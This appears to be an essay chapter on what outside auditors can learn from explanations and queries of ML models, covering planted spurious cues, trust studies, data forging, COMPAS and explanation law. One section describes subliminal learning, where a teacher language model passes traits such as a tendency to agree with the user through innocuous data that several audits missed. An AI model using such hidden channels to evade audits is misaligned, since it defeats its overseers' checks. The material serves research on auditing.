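Training a control takes data and skill, and the control should ideally have the same design as the original model, which the vendor may not disclose. An easier option is to add an invented mark to an image, one that the vendor's training images are very unlikely to contain. If the mark doesn't change the system's output but the method still highlights it, the method tends to wrongly highlight small, conspicuous objects.

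### A test with planted cues

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal a spurious signal that the user doesn't suspect. They planted cues in the training images for three tasks: estimating the maturity of a child's hand bones from X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognizing ten breeds of dog. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in only one class. For the hand X-rays, this was the class of children who had not reached puberty.

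To confirm that a model relied on a cue for a class, the researchers added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to other classes. They then counted how often the model switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

They then tested three kinds of explanation. The first was attribution, using plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (which keeps only positive signals as it works backward through the network). The second was a concept method, TCAV. The third used influence functions to rank the training images by their effect on the model's error for a given image.

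For the attribution methods, Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar pairs of heatmaps looked. As a rule of thumb, they count scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods for hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | What a high score suggests | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on images with the cue, against a map of the cue alone | The method finds a known cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
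| Spurious and normal models on images without the cue | The method gives no warning of an unknown cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models on images with the cue | The method raises false alarms | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The methods found the tag when the image contained it, but they missed the blur even when it was present. Guided Backpropagation was best at finding the tag. It also had the highest scores in the other two rows, so its heatmaps changed least between a model that relied on the tag and one that didn't. Earlier research found that methods of this type barely respond to the weights in a network's higher layers.

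The scores for unknown cues are harder to interpret. For the tag, the other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity, so the two models' heatmaps did look different on images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods fail to reveal an unknown cue. The scores alone don't establish this, but the conclusion is reasonable for a user who has only one model and so can't compare its heatmap with a normal model's.

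TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically. It did not detect the blur even when they tested for it, though it raised fewer false alarms than the attribution methods. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as particular joints in the hand, the results for spurious and normal models did not differ significantly, so a user who did not think to test for a tag would not have noticed a problem.

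Ranking the training images worked for all three cues if the user knew what to look for. Given an image with the cue, a spurious model's top-ranked training images contained the cue more often. More of them also came from the correct class, which someone unaware of the cue could take as a good sign. An outsider couldn't use this method because it needs the training images.

### What participants made of the explanations

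Adebayo and colleagues then gave explanations of dog-breed models to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told only one of two groups that the model might rely on a spurious signal. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
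|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had no warning did not reject the spurious model, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Their median rating was 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only the model's predictions, so the explanations at most made them more hesitant. Among participants who had the warning, only those using TCAV rejected the model, and TCAV works only for visible cues. The ratings measure willingness to recommend a model, which is not quite the same as finding the cue.

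A user who already suspects a particular cue may not need an explanation method. The clinician could add the corner label to X-rays that the system rates as healthy and count how many ratings change. This test requires only the ability to query the system, and Adebayo and colleagues used it to determine which of their models relied on a spurious cue.

The results for unsuspected cues are discouraging, but they cover only three families of methods. DeGrave and colleagues' audits with generated images did reveal cues that nobody had named in advance.

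### The reply: information that people miss

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that the similarity scores Adebayo and colleagues used to measure success have no clear zero point and cannot be compared across kinds of explanation. In a toy example, Cardozo and colleagues constructed ideal heatmaps that highlighted exactly what each model used, and heatmaps of pure noise. On the measure for known cues, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965.

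They instead test whether a program can learn to recognize a spurious model from its explanations. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30. If the explanations carried no information about the cue, the classifier would be right about half the time.

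The images were simple computer-drawn shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture. With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of images and at least 98.7% of the time on the other. With influential training examples, it was right 68% to 89% of the time across both sets. With a concept-extraction method other than TCAV, it was right 57% to 74% of the time.

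Most surprisingly, the classifier could still judge the models from heatmaps of pictures that did not contain the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it. On the second set of images, it was correct at least 98% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would help a person identify the spurious models. They conclude that explanations often contain a good deal of information that people can't perceive about spurious signals.

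I think both papers can be right. The classifier learned from 140 models with known answers, all involving the cue it would later have to detect, so the cue was unknown only in that nobody described it to the classifier. A clinician with one vendor's system has no such collection and couldn't easily create one without knowing which cue to plant. Real X-rays are also much more varied than drawings of simple shapes.

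### Examples or feature scores?

Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study of image tasks by Nguyen and colleagues, in which heatmaps of feature importance helped people no more than the nearest training images did. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) uses feature importance to choose which similar cases to show. This helped non-experts notice the model's errors without making them less confident in its correct classifications. Someone without the training data could choose among their own cases in the same way, although neither study tested that.

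### Clearer explanations of a biased model

A good explanation of a bad model should make people trust the model less. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues tested this in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) with 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The model recommended loans for 24% of men but only 1.4% of women. Participants saw its decisions on seven applications, with explanations in one of several formats. Two of the applicants were identical except for their sex, and the model approved only one of them.

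In one experiment with a biased model, all participants saw charts of how the output would change with each feature, and half could also see each feature's effect stated explicitly. The explicit statements raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, and lowered trust by 0.26. In another experiment, replacing the biased model with a fairer one raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Trust moved in the right direction in both experiments, but not by a large amount.

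Less reassuringly, changing only how the same biased model was displayed raised trust by about 0.2 standard deviations. Participants also trusted the model far more when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them. The comprehension questions were mostly about what the display showed, such as which feature counted most. The study therefore measures how well people read explanations, and provides little evidence of whether they could predict the model's decisions without one.

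### Accurate but irrelevant information

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, studied a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% from predicting that everyone passes.

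The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions. One group got only basic information about the model. A second also got accuracy figures, and a third got those plus charts of each candidate's features and profiles of similar candidates. All the additions were accurate, but none helped a reader judge whether the model was fair.

Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with basic information. Twelve of the 28 people in the basic group reported a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully identified the rule.

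A party that supplies an explanation may shape it to suit its own interests, so even a long, accurate explanation needs testing. Here a single query could have exposed the problem, because changing only the race or gender of a candidate predicted to fail would have changed the prediction to a pass. Participants could not run that query because they could only read what the researchers gave them.

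### False trust in a language model's explanations

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked five groups of 25 people to judge a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. The participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly.

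| What accompanied the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the chain of thought and the one-sided argument persuade people without informing them. Seeing the full chain of thought made people much more likely to accept correct answers but barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. Their false trust rate, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for the group with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided argument and 40.9% for arguments on both sides.

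Only adding arguments both for and against an answer clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of correct ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance. An applicant could still ask for arguments both for and against a refusal, since there is no downside to asking.

Participants were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different language model had written the argument after seeing the answer, so the argument could not have influenced the answer.

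### When people don't read the explanation

All these checks assume that somebody reads the explanation carefully. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that people often don't. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Most groups also saw which features had influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. The analysis covered 283 people.

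The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the plainly wrong option. Of those who saw it, 87% did not follow it. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. But participants generally spent only about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that didn't.

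When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Text explanations were especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%).

A clinician is therefore most likely to skip the explanation when the pneumonia detector confirms a diagnosis the clinician already suspected. A detector that relies on the corner label would often be right in such cases, and its heatmap might highlight the label. Checking a few randomly chosen explanations of correct results would give the clinician a chance to notice that the detector relies on the label.

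## What a finding can and cannot be used to show

Suppose the clinician adds corner labels to clean X-rays and finds that the pneumonia detector responds to them. This finding alone does not justify telling the vendor that its training images carried such labels, the hospital that the detector is unreliable, or a patient that a diagnosis was wrong. Each claim needs different evidence, some of which an outsider cannot get.

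### "The output depends on this feature"

Two queries are enough for an outsider to prove that the score depends on debt payments. Changing only the applicant's debt payments, from 3 to 2, raises the score from 0.434 to 0.976. The proof requires no training data and no theory of how the model works, provided the lender runs the same model on both inputs.

It is much harder to show that a model ignores an input than to show that it uses one. For someone earning 60,000, the score is 1.000 whether debt payments are 1 or 3, so an auditor who tested only high earners would wrongly conclude that the lender ignores debts. A finding of "no effect" applies only to the values and combinations tested.

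### "This record was in the training data"

The loan model shows why outputs seldom support this claim. Take applicants with debt payments of 3. B and C had the same income, and their debt payments of 4 and 2 are equally far from 3, so the two always get the same K. The model approves an applicant when the borrowers who repaid have at least as much K as those who defaulted:

K(C) + K(D) + K(E) ≥ K(A) + K(B)

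K(B) and K(C) cancel, which leaves K(D) + K(E) ≥ K(A). The lender would have used the same rule if its records had not included B and C, so someone who saw every decision at this debt level could not tell whether the lender had five records or three.

More access helps to some extent. Without B and C, the applicant's score would be 0.119 instead of 0.434, so someone who sees scores could notice the difference. Decisions at other debt levels also differ. For example, at an income of 20,000 and debt payments of 2, the five-record model gives 0.936 and the three-record model gives 0.002.

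But even someone who knew every possible score could not tell whether the data contained each of the five records once or twice, because duplicating every record doubles both sums in the score formula and the factors of two cancel.

Access to the weights doesn't remove the problem. The straight-line rule depends only on a few totals for the past borrowers, such as the sum of their incomes, so any group with the same totals produces the same rule. For example, if A and B stayed in the records and three other people who repaid replaced C, D and E, the rule would be the same as long as the totals were.

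| | C, D and E | Three substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt payments | (3, 2), (5, 3), (6, 1) | (6⅓, 2), (4⅓, 1), (3⅓, 3) |
| Sum of incomes | 14 | 14 |
| Sum of debt payments | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of squared incomes | 70 | 70 |
| Sum of squared debt payments | 14 | 14 |
| Sum of income × debt payments | 27 | 27 |

The three fitted numbers are exactly the same for both groups. One of the substitutes, with debt payments of 3 and an income of about 33,300, was more like the applicant than anyone in the original records, and repaid. An applicant who concluded from the refusal that the most similar past borrower had defaulted could therefore be wrong.

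### Different data, same network

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) extend the point to neural networks in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They ask whether a model's final weights could ever prove that a company had carried out machine unlearning, which means removing a person's data from a trained model on request.

Developers usually train a network on small batches of cases and move the weights by the average of the steps that the cases in the batch call for. With b cases in a batch, the probability that this average lies more than ε from the average for the whole population is at most:

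σ² / (b·ε²)

Here σ² measures how much the steps for single cases vary. The bound shrinks toward zero as b grows, so two large batches that share no cases will probably move the weights by nearly the same amount. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that, for any tolerance, however small, almost every dataset is part of a larger dataset that could be replaced, step by step, with entirely different cases without changing the weights by more than the tolerance at any step.

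They also tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they searched for batches without that image that would produce the same steps. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights typically differed from the originals by about one millionth.

The theorem applies only if both datasets come from the same population and the company is free to choose the batch size and collect as many cases as it likes. An auditor may therefore still be able to tell from the weights what kind of data a model learned from, such as loans rather than X-rays, but generally can't use them to prove that a particular borrower was or wasn't in that data.

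Later work found such substitutions harder to disguise than the theorem might suggest. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors from substitute batches with the tiny differences that arise from repeating the same training step on other hardware. The substitutes' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector could detect them. Suliman and colleagues also conjecture that, although unlimited exact substitutes may exist in theory, finding ones with valid values, such as pixel values between 0 and 255, may be computationally infeasible.

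*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) estimates how rare substitutes are. The set of cases whose step matches a given step to within ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of features and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 10, making ε ten times smaller makes this bound 100,000 times smaller. A company would therefore have to use very unusual cases, which an inspector could notice.

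These results are compatible with the theorem because Thudi and colleagues hold the tolerance fixed and let the batches grow, while Dixit and colleagues tighten the tolerance. But the replies help only an inspector who can replay the training from a log of batches and intermediate weights. The applicant has no such log, and neither does an auditor who holds only the finished model.

Proving that a model was trained on particular data is possible in special cases. Unlike membership inference, planted random strings and word-for-word reproduction can provide this proof, and Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) also accept a watermark in the data. All three suit an author or a publisher much better than a borrower, who can't plant a random string in a bank's records.

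### When the data itself is hard to read

Suppose a developer did publish its training data. With language models, people can read every line and still miss what the model learned.

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
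2. They discard every reply that contains anything besides numbers in the right format.
3. They train a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

An auditor who read the student's additional training data would find nothing but numbers.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In one test with wolves as the favorite animal, the student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as the training. With an empty system prompt, the rate was only 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the model's weights instead of training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter.

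*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found otherwise. In Pythia-160M, a small model, the preference passed to students even when training adjusted all the weights. It also passed between models that differed in starting weights, training text, size or design, though much more weakly. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training text in a different order, 19% exceeded every control student, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

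Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, which destroyed any pattern within the lists. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, but only 5% to 36% did in OLMo, another model family. The frequencies are easy to count, but nobody looking at them would recognize a preference for elephants.

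Such data can sometimes be decoded using the model that generated it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) searches for the instruction under which that model would have been most likely to write the numbers. The method named the correct animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven more conventional search methods never did. It even worked on some data that had failed to change the student. The data therefore contained the information, but extracting it required the original model's weights.

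The effect occurs with ordinary text as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up a teacher model's preference from its faithful paraphrases of such text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18 when the text contradicted it.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) reports that how a model carries a trait determines which checks can detect it. In one experiment, Madl removed a commercial name from everything the student model learned to predict. The student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, because the teacher model's probabilities for related words carried the preference. Scanning the finished model for unusually likely words can catch this. But when the trait was a tendency to agree with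 the user, the student acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency, and four audits missed it. Madl recommends controlling which models and data go into training, because no check of the finished model was enough.

The experiments concern training data that another model wrote or selected, so a lender whose records describe real borrowers has little reason to worry about their results. But many developers train language models on data that other models wrote or selected. For those language models, the fact that the training data never mentions something is poor evidence that the model didn't learn it.

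### "The rule is sound"

An explanation can describe a model's rule accurately even if the rule is unsound, meaning that it is wrong about the world. For example, a surrogate may correctly show that the lender's model refuses people with heavy debts, even though the debts had nothing to do with why B defaulted.

Philosophers disagree about how much a simplified explanation helps people understand even the model itself. Critics object that a surrogate merely rationalizes the decision, because it calculates its answers in a completely different way from the original and sometimes gives different ones. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that many respectable scientific models also differ from what they represent. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it still helps people understand why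 a heated tire gets harder. On Fleisher's view, an explanation can provide real understanding without matching the original perfectly or working the same way.

This is a good answer to the claim that surrogates can never explain anything, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular one. Physicists know that the gas law breaks down at high pressure. A surrogate also needs a known range of use, and its user can establish one only by testing the surrogate. For example, the decision tree that refuses everyone with debt payments above 2.5 and income below 3.5 agrees with the lender's model on 19 of 20 inputs. But it approves a person at (4, 4), whom the model refuses with a score of 0.27, so that person would gain a false belief from the tree.

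Emily Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world limits understanding more than the model's complexity does. Fleisher reports that Sullivan calls this problem "link uncertainty," meaning that people don't know how the parts of a model correspond to the features of the world that it tracks. The loan formula is an example, since anyone can read it in full and still learn nothing about why people default. To find that out, a researcher would have to study borrowers, for instance by comparing similar people whose debts changed for unrelated reasons.

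Another option is to judge the model by its track record. Huang and Grote describe the standard approach in machine learning as estimating a model's reliability from its errors on cases with known outcomes, which doesn't require knowing how the model works. Suppose the clinician runs the detector on 400 archived X-rays and it classifies 380 correctly. Its accuracy on similar patients is then about 95%, give or take two percentage points.

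The estimate holds only while future patients resemble the archived ones. A detector that relies on the corner label could have an excellent record until the hospital buys a new scanner. Huang and Grote note that some researchers use explanations to look for such problems, while others regard explanations as a sanity check and prefer direct measures, such as software that flags unusual inputs. The record shows how often the detector has been right, and finding that it relies on the label gives the clinician a reason to expect that its accuracy won't last.

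Lenders have the additional problem that they learn whether approved applicants repay but not whether refused ones would have. A lender could therefore see nearly all its approved applicants repay while refusing many others who would have repaid.

### "The system discriminates"

A single query can be enough to support a claim about one person. If changing only an applicant's race turns a refusal into an approval, Huang and Grote think the applicant has grounds to demand that the lender revoke the decision. But this doesn't show that the model treats the whole group worse, and a model that gives two groups similar results on average may still discriminate against one person. A claim about groups requires a representative sample of applicants and a choice of what to measure.

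The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, shows how much that decision matters. Northpointe, the company behind the score, kept the formula secret. In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* compared the scores of defendants in Florida with what they later did. It found that the system wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

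This finding required only scores and outcomes, so the secrecy of the formula did not prevent it. Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, replied with a report on what it called accuracy equity and predictive parity. Its *Response to ProPublica* alleges statistical errors and a false conclusion of racial bias. Predictive parity means that people with the same label reoffend at the same rate in each group. A score can pass this test and still produce the disparity ProPublica found, as invented figures for two groups of 100 people show.

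| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffended after a high-risk label | 35 of 50 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Reoffended after a low-risk label | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Labeled high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 15 of 55 (27%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

People with the same label are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but among people who don't reoffend, those in Group 1 are three times as likely to be labeled high-risk. The difference arises because more people in Group 1 reoffend. Access to the formula wouldn't settle which of these measures should be used to judge discrimination, since that is a moral and legal question.

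The formula does matter for another of ProPublica's claims. ProPublica used regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while accounting for others, to separate race from criminal history, later offenses, age and gender. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher risk score for any future crime and 77% more likely to get one for violent crime. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that the regression was meant to test whether race was related to high scores after accounting for these factors, not to predict who would reoffend.

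A regression's result depends on whether it accounts for the other factors correctly. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partially reconstructed COMPAS from public data. They concluded that the score seems to fall with age along a curve, contrary to its developer's description. After they subtracted their estimate of this curve, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race.

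In the loan model, a curved effect of debt can look like discrimination. Suppose four applicants each earn 30,000. Two belong to group P and have debt payments of 1 and 3, and two belong to group Q and both have debt payments of 2. The scores in P are 1.000 and 0.434, an average of 0.717, while both scores in Q are 0.976. Because the groups have the same average debt, a regression that assumes a straight-line effect of debt will estimate that belonging to P lowers a person's score by 0.26. The model has no information about groups, and this estimated effect comes entirely from fitting a straight line to a curve.

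Rudin and colleagues showed that a different explanation fits the public data. This undermines ProPublica's inference but does not prove that COMPAS ignores race. Neither team had the formula or every defendant's full answers to the questionnaire behind the score. With query access, they could have changed one answer at a time and seen whether the score changed.

Even that would have left part of the dispute open. Race isn't on the questionnaire, so an auditor would have to test answers that correlate with it, such as the number of past arrests. If more arrests raised the score, examining the model still wouldn't show whether arrests reflect how people behave or where the police patrol.

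### "This decision is wrong"

Rudin and colleagues also list defendants with low scores for violence despite long criminal histories. Some of these scores may come from mistakes in the records, one of several ways a generally accurate model can be wrong about one person.

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that someone can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove the decision wrong.

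Contesting a decision differs from seeking recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. Recourse assumes that the decision was fine and that the lender and the applicant are cooperating. Someone who contests a decision suspects an error that the lender may prefer to hide. An applicant seeking recourse needs to know about features they can change, such as debts, but evidence of discrimination usually concerns fixed features such as race, so a single counterfactual explanation will rarely serve both purposes.

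Discrimination is one of three kinds of error that Huang and Grote work through. Their example is Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he would have got an interview if his test results had been better. He would hardly have a case without that counterfactual, but it isn't sufficient. He also had to show that his illness explained his results and that it did not affect his work. For the latter he had reports from earlier jobs, which no query to an employer's model could have produced.

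The second kind is a failure to generalize, in which a pattern that is right for most people is wrong for a particular person. In a hypothetical case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet. The pattern is reasonable in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron in the body. The counterfactual helps him only because he knows this, and many patients in his position would not see the connection.

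Mistakes in the input are the third kind, and explanations are an inefficient way to find them. Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual would expose the mistake if it named a ratio she already meets, but it might just as easily mention her savings instead. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. The refused applicant should also start by checking the record. If the true debt payments are 8,700 a year and a clerk rounded them up to 9,000, the correct score is 0.532 and the lender should have approved the loan.

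Huang and Grote propose limited queries, and for errors that are harder to find, they would add the help of a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the field. They compare the case worker to a doctor who asks the right questions of a patient with unexplained headaches. The patient knows more about their own life but not which parts of it matter. Someone with few queries could test the most plausible suspicions first or spread the queries over different kinds of features. A model card, a short document about how a model performs, could narrow the search if it listed the features that matter most on average.

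The proposal costs much more than sending a letter, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable. They acknowledge that people who learn how a model works could game it, and that those who are already well off would find this easiest.

### What the law provides

European law has moved toward explanations that people can use. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data about them would have changed the result might be sufficient. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. A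 company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, to 2 August 2028. Until those duties apply, the right may be of little practical use to a refused borrower. Article 86 also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so the clinician's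 patients would probably have to rely on other laws.

The Act's requirement to publish a summary of training content has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. "Debt payments too high relative to income" would probably be specific enough. The lender would not have to say that cutting those payments by 200 a year would have changed the decision.

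None of these rules would let the applicant see the records of A to E.
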